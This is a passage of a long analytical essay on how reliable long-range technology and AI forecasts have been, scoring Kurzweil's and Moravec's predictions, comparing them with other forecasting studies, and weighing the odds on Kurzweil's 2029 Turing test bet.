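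Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment", and thought even 30% was much better than chance. The criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported, but the comparison with chance isn't, because nobody knows what score chance would produce. A random guess about the future would almost always be wrong, while a cautious person could score close to 100% by predicting that little would change. A better comparison would be with other people's predictions from 1999, scored in the same way.

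### Two predictions scored both ways

Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", connected by a local network, and he rated this essentially correct. His example was a person at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player or a headset in their pockets and a computer and printer in front of them. That is about half a dozen devices, so he counted the processors inside them. He also counted each core, the part of a chip that runs programs, as a computer, and said that chips with several cores would soon take the number past twelve.

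Under Armstrong's rules, however, a volunteer would probably have rated the prediction "false", or "weakly false" if generous. A reader in 1999 would not have called a printer a computer, let alone each core of a chip, and "typically" should describe an ordinary American rather than someone at a well-equipped desk. The devices also have to share a network. The two years of grace would not have changed the rating. The prediction therefore adds a full point to Kurzweil's total but nothing to the volunteers'.

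The two methods agree, or nearly agree, on the second prediction, that "most portable computers do not have keyboards". Kurzweil rated it correct because phones, cameras, music players and tablets outnumbered laptops. Armstrong's rules let volunteers work out what a term means from the surrounding text, which here describes devices that make phone calls and give directions, a description that fits smartphones well. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer listed the prediction among those marked true and thought it impressive. Another reader objected that notebooks still outsold tablets and that people didn't use phones in place of notebooks. "True" seems the better answer, but someone who thinks of a portable computer as a laptop would reasonably choose "false".

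### Where the scores come apart

Many of the disagreements are about how common a technology has to be for a prediction to count as correct. One reader of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil called a technology "common" once people could buy it, and "typical" once it was no longer surprising to see. Most people expect more from those words. Kurzweil wrote in the book that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", and he defended this prediction by pointing to products from companies such as Microvision and NEC and noting that he had never claimed such displays would be common. He was literally right, but someone who had invested in them in 1999 because of his prediction would probably have been disappointed by 2011.

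He read his critics' wording more strictly than his own. His book predicted that translating telephones would be commonly used "for many language pairs". By his own account, none were on sale in early June 2009, and he defended the prediction by citing phone apps that came out later that year. The best known, Jibbigo, launched in October with Spanish and English and added three more language pairs in 2010.

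Loose definitions can also leave a prediction with little content. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, meaning they would be too small to notice. IEEE Spectrum points out that if pocket devices count, computers had already disappeared when he spoke, since many in the audience probably carried one. On that reading, he predicted only that such devices would improve and sell well.

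Dividing one claim into several can raise or lower the score. In the 2009 chapter, cars steer themselves on "intelligent roads", mainly on long journeys, while local roads remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so the passage is 50% accurate if scored as two statements but wrong if scored as one. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, he loses four points for one mistake. This is partly why 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts would.

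The score also depends on how strict the rater is. A reader who rechecked the ten predictions Armstrong had rated himself gave Kurzweil 10–20% instead of 50%, because the reader required every part of a prediction to be basically right. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gave Kurzweil 7%. Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his few failures and ignored the rest. The volunteers' random lists answer that complaint well, because the volunteers could not choose only the predictions that had failed.

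Volunteers can still be biased or misinformed. They may not know that a product exists, just as Kurzweil may overestimate how many people use it. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction to see whether their ratings changed. Another suggested giving half of them reversed statements, such as "technology X will not be ubiquitous". If people tended to agree with both versions, that would mean vague wording was inflating the scores.

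Similar disputes could arise over the bet. The Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving* praised Rennie's article and said that adjudicating predictions can be "sticky". Long Now may have to adjudicate this one, though the bet is decided by votes and ranks, which leave less room for interpretation than a phrase like "commonly used".

### Technology and the people who use it

Kurzweil was better at predicting which technologies would exist than how widely people would use them. By 2009 people could dictate to their phones, and a dictation app became one of the most popular free apps for the iPhone. But the book had predicted that people would create most text by speaking, and they went on typing. It also predicted that keyboards would be rare by 2019.

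In the 2019 chapter, most meetings take place remotely, and human teachers often work at a distance from their students. People had the technology by 2019 but mostly preferred not to use it this way. A year later, the pandemic made both predictions temporarily true without any new invention, a change that could not have been predicted from a curve of computing prices.

The five statements that every volunteer rated false were about virtual reality. They included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and a simulated sense of touch so convincing that people often preferred it to physical contact. Here the technology itself fell short, so people had little to adopt. The two best-scoring statements were that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption. Armstrong thought the second was far from obvious in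 1999.

Other subjects gave mixed or poor results:

- **Hardware.** The supercomputer prediction was about three years late. Three-dimensional circuits made from carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon, and the price of computing missed its target even though the 2019 chapter allows $4,000 for a machine as fast as a brain.
- **Biology.** The book puts life expectancy at over 100 by 2019, but in 2010 Kurzweil himself gave it as close to 80. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recalls another claim, from 2009, that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty, and finds no sign that it worked.
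- **The economy.** The 2009 chapter describes ten years of continuous expansion with occasional corrections, and the financial crisis of 2008 spoiled that. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, picked out a related forecast of growth and falling prices as its favorite failure from a review in *Forbes* by Alex Knapp, who found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.
- **Software.** One reader who had followed both assessments thought Kurzweil did much better here. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps became good enough for ordinary use only in the last few years before 2020, too late for the 2009 chapter but in time for several predictions in the next one.

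Chess is the closest parallel to the Turing test. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Both contests have a recognizable winner and require one successful machine rather than millions of customers. His failed predictions about virtual reality and dictation are therefore weaker evidence against the 2029 date than his overall scores suggest. His tendency to predict things a few years too early is more relevant, because the bet has no grace period.

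### What the 1999 book predicted about the test

The book also describes progress toward the Turing test, and secondary lists do not always reproduce it correctly. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, a page in an online collection of AI predictions, quotes him as predicting for 2019 that "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test", and marks this wrong. In the book, that prediction belongs to 2029, with a qualification that the list omits. The three chapters actually give this sequence:

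| Year | State of the Turing test in the book |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Computers still fail, but people are increasingly confident of a pass within one or two decades |
| 2019 | There are "prevalent reports" of passes, but the judges are too unsophisticated or the interviews too short to satisfy knowledgeable observers |
| 2029 | Computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms" of the test, while people still dispute whether machines equal humans in every kind of intelligence |

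The list also counts it against Kurzweil that machines were not claiming to be conscious in 2019. That was another prediction for 2029.

The description of 2019 was right about the kind of dispute that would arise, but about six years early. The best-known claim by 2019 was for Eugene Goostman in 2014, which hardly amounts to prevalent reports. The description fits 2025 and 2026 much better, when language models beat people in three-party tests and critics objected to the short games and undemanding judges. The same delay would move the 2029 stage to about 2035, though one delay is a weak basis for predicting another.

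Kurzweil illustrated the 2019 stage with an imaginary judge named Molly. At first she can't tell the computer from the human foil, but after about twenty minutes she identifies it because it doesn't sound sympathetic enough when it describes being angry with its daughter. Some less sophisticated judges can't tell them apart at all. The San Diego researchers' longest games lasted fifteen minutes, less time than Molly needed, so their results are compatible with his story.

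The 2029 prediction, as worded, is easier to satisfy than the bet. "Apparently valid" doesn't specify who has to accept the test, and an enthusiastic scorer could argue that models have already met the description. Kapor and Kurzweil removed most of that ambiguity three years later when they agreed on rules for the bet.

### Moravec's moving date

Moravec's forecasts concerned the computing power needed for human-level robots. In his 2004 account, Moravec describes how the date moved from the 1980s to about 2030:

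| When he made the forecast | Machine he had in mind | Expected date | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A trillion operations per second, from a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 | His first estimate |
| Late 1970s | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories put into theirs | Late 1990s | No Apollo project for AI had appeared |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Even an AI supercomputer looked unlikely, and he had raised his brain estimate |
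| 1990s | 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 | About 2030 | He had raised the estimate again, but computing was getting cheaper faster |

Moravec based his first forecast on the price of transistors, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel was by then putting a whole computer on a chip. Moravec estimated that engineers could connect a million of these chips to reach a trillion operations per second for a few billion dollars, and then use the growing machine to develop the software.

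Most of the later delay follows from the smaller budgets he assumed. If "a few billion" means $3 billion and computing becomes a hundred times cheaper every decade, as transistors had done, then cutting the budget to $1,000, a factor of 3 million, adds about 32 years. Raising the requirement from one trillion to 100 trillion operations per second adds another 10.

1984 + 32 + 10 = 2026

This is close to the date of about 2030 that he reached in the 1990s, so his view of how fast hardware would improve had changed little. In 1974 he had instead misjudged how willing governments or companies would be to spend billions of dollars on AI, much as Kurzweil misjudged how willing people would be to dictate.

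The money did not come for decades. AI laboratories worked with computers of about 1 MIPS until around 1990, because as prices fell they got cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Speeds then rose to 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s, and robots began to manage tasks such as long-distance driving. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations per second, but none was available for robotics. Virginia Tech built one in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

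Moravec's later hardware forecasts have held up well. By 2020, the start of the range he gave in the mid-1980s, a $10,000 graphics processor was about ten times as fast as he had predicted. His target of 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 was also met early, if one accepts Kurzweil's data for 2023. Measured by the ordinary 32-bit speed of a 2025 graphics card, hardware had reached about two-thirds of that target five years before his target date. Kurzweil's curve reaches the same level in 2016, so his forecast was too early by about as much as Moravec's was too late.

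Moravec predicted more than the hardware. His 1988 forecast that human-level robots would be common by 2038 could still come true.

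## How reliable long-range technology and AI forecasts have been

Two forecasters, Kurzweil and Moravec, are too few to show how much confidence a thirty-year technology forecast deserves. Larger collections of old predictions give a rough guide, and in two of the best documented, slightly under half of the predictions made several decades ahead came true. A single predicted date for AI is harder to assess because so many people have named one that a few will be right by luck.

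### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast as 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 (a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("not yet"), 4 (wrong) or 5 (baffling). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

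This is a fairly strict standard. If seven experts gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail.

Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers and communications: cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, saw the same pattern in the Hudson Institute's work. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have greatly overestimated advances in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated them only in electronics. Kay also noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them. Similarly, Kurzweil's readers could dictate their letters by 2009 but kept typing them.

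Albright argues that trends last because falling costs let more people experiment, and their contributions lower costs further. This supports Kurzweil's decision to extrapolate the price of computing. But a long trend may not continue. US energy use had also grown for decades, and Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) reports that many major studies overestimated how much energy the country would use in 2000, because forecasters made too little allowance for surprises.

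Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than their results justified. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), by Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser, estimates how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list. They rated 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%. Everything on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance.

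Even on a kinder reading, in which they thought 90% of the innovations each had at least a 65% chance, they should have expected almost 60 to come true. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites research in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question were right 70–80% of the time.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser looked for other studies like Albright's and found few that taught him much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that this is because many old forecasts are too vague to check and others were easy to get right. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and whether it was correct depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. A 1980 forecast precisely put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 5% of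 the true figure, but population changes slowly and demographers could already count most of the people who would be alive.

Judging a forecaster's skill requires knowing how well a simple method, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, would have done on the same questions. Hardly anyone collected such a baseline at the time. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and few had reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study, Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, but Muehlhauser found its results difficult to learn from for some of the same reasons.

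The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor avoids several of these problems because it has written rules, a deadline, an adjudicator, and two people who care about the outcome. But it doesn't include a probability. Long Bets allows only even odds, so Kurzweil's acceptance implies that he thought his chance of winning was above 50%, but not whether he thought it was 55% or 99%, and if he loses, no one will be able to calculate how overconfident he was.

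The best-designed forecasting experiments cover much shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to forecast world politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, but the "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 results were mostly for three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked Tetlock's figures and found that accuracy had moved toward chance, though by less than he had assumed. People often cite Tetlock's work for the stronger claim that accuracy falls to chance after about five years. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, mostly used questions that resolved within six months. Skill at such questions may carry over to thirty-year technology forecasts, but nobody has demonstrated that it does.

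### Three science-fiction writers

One way to get a fairer sample is to choose forecasters whose fame doesn't depend on having been right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom readers remember for their stories.

Arb's researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. They marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already well known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. The table leaves out the ambiguous ones. The column on economy and culture is the total minus the predictions about technical capabilities.

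| Writer | All predictions correct | Technical capabilities | Technology's effects on economy and culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

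Like Kurzweil, all three writers predicted what machines would be able to do more accurately than how machines would change the economy and culture. A Turing test concerns what one machine can do, so the higher accuracy figure, the one for capabilities, is more relevant.

The predictions varied in quality as much as in score. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke thought robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as his claim that nobody would travel through time.

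Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but far from hopeless. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The data also have weaknesses. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The raters knew how things had turned out when they judged difficulty, so they may have rated predictions as more difficult because they came true. That may be why Clarke appears to have done better on difficult predictions than on the rest. Counting the 69 ambiguous predictions as failures lowers the overall score from 44% to 37%.

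The 44% is close to Albright's 45%, but partly by coincidence. Karnofsky mentions two other studies with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which he finds hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. A 40–50% chance is a reasonable starting point for a specific thirty-year prediction that was not obvious at the time. For predictions about computing, the starting point should probably be a little higher.

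### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Forecasts of AI have a worse reputation than forecasts of technology in general, largely because of a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The study used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong, who also organized the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

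They tested two popular jokes about the field. The data didn't support the first, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The data gave more support to the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. Among the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%).

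Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded in 2012 that experts did no better than anyone else, and that then-current predictions looked just like the 15 that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because those were bound to be mostly short-range. A forecast made in 1970 for 2020, for example, could not yet have failed.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was simply a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, one option being "expert authority". Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides, because they sometimes gave reasons for their dates and sometimes didn't. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there was an error, and Armstrong recalculated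 the figures for four groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remains after the correction in every group except the last, though the groups are small. The corrected figures also show that expectations depend on who is making the forecast. People who choose to work on human-level AI expect it sooner, and those who publish dates are probably more optimistic than those who don't. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, most expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least fifty years, until 2022 or later. Their answer has proved much more accurate than Moravec's 1974 forecast of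 about 1984.

### Experts on the Turing test itself

Most surveys of AI experts have been about human-level AI in general, but Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel also included the Turing test in theirs. Their 2011 paper, *How long until human-level AI?*, reports the answers of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave a 10% chance of a pass by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A straight line between the first two points gives about 28% by the end of 2029.

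Some participants asked which Turing test the researchers meant. The researchers suggested imagining an hour-long version, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one with tricks. By that standard, the median forecast of 2040 is still untested, because nobody has given a language model an hour of continuous questioning. Models passed the five-minute test in 2025, so if participants had that version in mind, their median was about fifteen years too late.

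The forecasters' reasons are more informative than the dates they predicted. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a disagreement over whether a machine would pass the Turing test before or after it did science worthy of a Nobel Prize. One participant thought the science would come first, because a machine capable of it would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass the test. Another thought that a machine capable of powerful, creative thinking would probably be easier to build than one that imitated a human mind. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend time and money teaching a computer to seem less intelligent than it was. Events since then favor these views. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, while no one had organized the test the bet requires.

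Most participants wrongly doubted that even $100 billion a year would bring the dates much closer, because they thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. Companies have since built language models largely by spending heavily on computing and data. Kurzweil's forecast relied on brain science but gave computing a more central role than the participants did.

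These experts were also unusually optimistic for their time. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of those polled thought computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". Most respondents did not specialize in AGI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and *Timeline of AI timelines* gives their combined estimate as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was early compared with the estimates of all these groups.

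### Short-range forecasts that were too slow

Over the past two years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. These forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, so they are relevant to what to expect between now and the end of 2029, but they can't show how reliable thirty-year forecasts are.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the arrival of AGI, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

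An earlier exercise had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table combines examples from both sources.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
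| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Newsletter readers | 40% by end of 2025 | 41% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks | Newsletter readers | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | Newsletter readers | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Newsletter readers | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30 billion |
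| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | Newsletter readers | 2% by end of 2025 | 0.6% |

The newsletter readers' forecast for FrontierMath was very close, while Todd's, made later and for a later date, was much too low. He thinks he failed to account for scores growing exponentially, and should have treated a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

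The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Armstrong and Sotala had warned about this kind of forecast. They thought that people are quite good at forecasting "grind", meaning steady work by many people, but that insight is very hard to forecast. Their warning is usually a reason to expect delays, but here the insight seems to have come early.

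Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, on several subjects, that had answers by mid-2025. But the Longterm Wiki's summary of the results reports that superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. This measure is unfair to cautious people because it leaves out the advances that didn't happen, so a forecaster who gave everything 100% would score perfectly. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups on the institute's expert panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

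Famous predictions can still be wrong because they expect events too soon. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five bold public predictions and marked four wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing claims and marks a forecast wrong even if it is off by only a few months. Todd would call some of these forecasts only slightly too optimistic, much as Kurzweil defended his supercomputer prediction.

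The recent forecasting errors slightly favor Kurzweil's side of the bet, because they suggest that people who judge AI by intuition today may underestimate what it can do in 2029. But most of the errors concern mathematics, programming and revenue, which companies work hard to improve, while hardly anyone is working to make a machine pass as an ordinary person for two hours.

### How luck can look like skill

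If a computer passes the Turing test in 2029, many people will credit Kurzweil with unusual foresight. The credit he would deserve depends partly on how many other people predicted dates.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 20 forecasters with no knowledge at all each pick a year at random from the same six decades. Later the event happens, and everyone agrees to call a forecast good if it falls in a particular seven-year window around that date. Each forecaster has a 7 in 60 chance of landing in the window, or about 12%. The chance that at least one of them does is

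1 − (53/60)^20 ≈ 92%

On average, two or three of the 20 forecasters would look prescient. With five forecasters, the chance that at least one would look prescient is 46%. With 95, the number of dated predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, at least one almost certainly would. The forecasters who guessed right would then get attention, and most of the others would be forgotten.

A correct date is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that one forecaster in 20 has real insight and a 60% chance of landing in the window, while the others guess. Among those who land in it, the share with real insight is

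(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.117) ≈ 21%

The success raises the probability of insight from 5% to 21%, but luck remains the likelier explanation.

Real forecasters don't choose at random, and their habits can make lucky successes even more common. If someone predicts every year that AI is twenty years away, one of those predictions will be right whenever AI arrives. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the recent advances in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Todd notes that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have understood something that others missed, but with thousands of people commenting on AI, someone was likely to have predicted the advances.

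A prediction is even easier to count as correct when the event is loosely defined. An admirer of Kurzweil could count the five-minute tests of 2025 as a pass, or accept a pass on a two-hour test in 2032 as close enough to 2029.

### Judging the 2029 forecast

Three things help to separate skill from luck: a stated mechanism that turns out to work, intermediate predictions that people can check, and a date that the forecaster fixes in advance and keeps. Kurzweil's forecast has all three, unlike most of the 95 forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala complained that a surprising number of forecasters relied only on their feelings, and named Kurzweil's 1999 book among the exceptions.

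Kurzweil was partly right about how conversational machines would come about. Cheaper computing did make them possible, but engineers did not get the software by studying the brain. Armstrong and Sotala say that an argument from computing power to AI is valid only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed. Kurzweil at least addressed this problem by arguing that brain scanning would reduce finding the missing insight to steady work.

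Armstrong and Sotala also propose testing a trend by imagining that history had gone differently in some respect the model ignores, then asking whether its prediction would still have held. They think Moore's law passes this test, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The 2029 date does less well. If far fewer people had put their writing on the internet, computing prices might have fallen just as quickly and Kurzweil's curve would have given the same year, but developers would have had much less text for training language models. If a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, it will be partly because of the supply of online text, which his calculation left out.

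Kurzweil's intermediate predictions are the weakest part of his forecast. Volunteers rated only 24% of his predictions for 2019 as true or mostly true, and $1,000 bought far less computing in 2023 than his curve required. His 2029 date has remained plausible because conversation took less computing than he had allowed and companies were willing to spend far more than $1,000. He can't take much credit for errors that happened to cancel out. His chess forecast, which came true a year before its deadline, was better evidence of skill.

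Kurzweil did best at keeping to his date. Armstrong and Sotala quoted his prediction of a pass by 2029 as one so clear that it needed no rewording. This was too generous, given how much depends on the version of the test, but he has never changed the year. His forecast therefore doesn't fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The date was thirty years off in 1999, came within the popular range of 16 to 25 years in 2004, and left it after 2013. He and Kapor also registered their bet in 2002, so nobody can say that admirers picked his forecast out from many others afterwards.

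This forecast also has a baseline for comparison, which Muehlhauser found to be rare. AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 gave a median date of 2040 for passing the Turing test. If a machine first passes a long test before mid-2034, Kurzweil's date of 2029 will have been closer than theirs, although they had ten more years of evidence.
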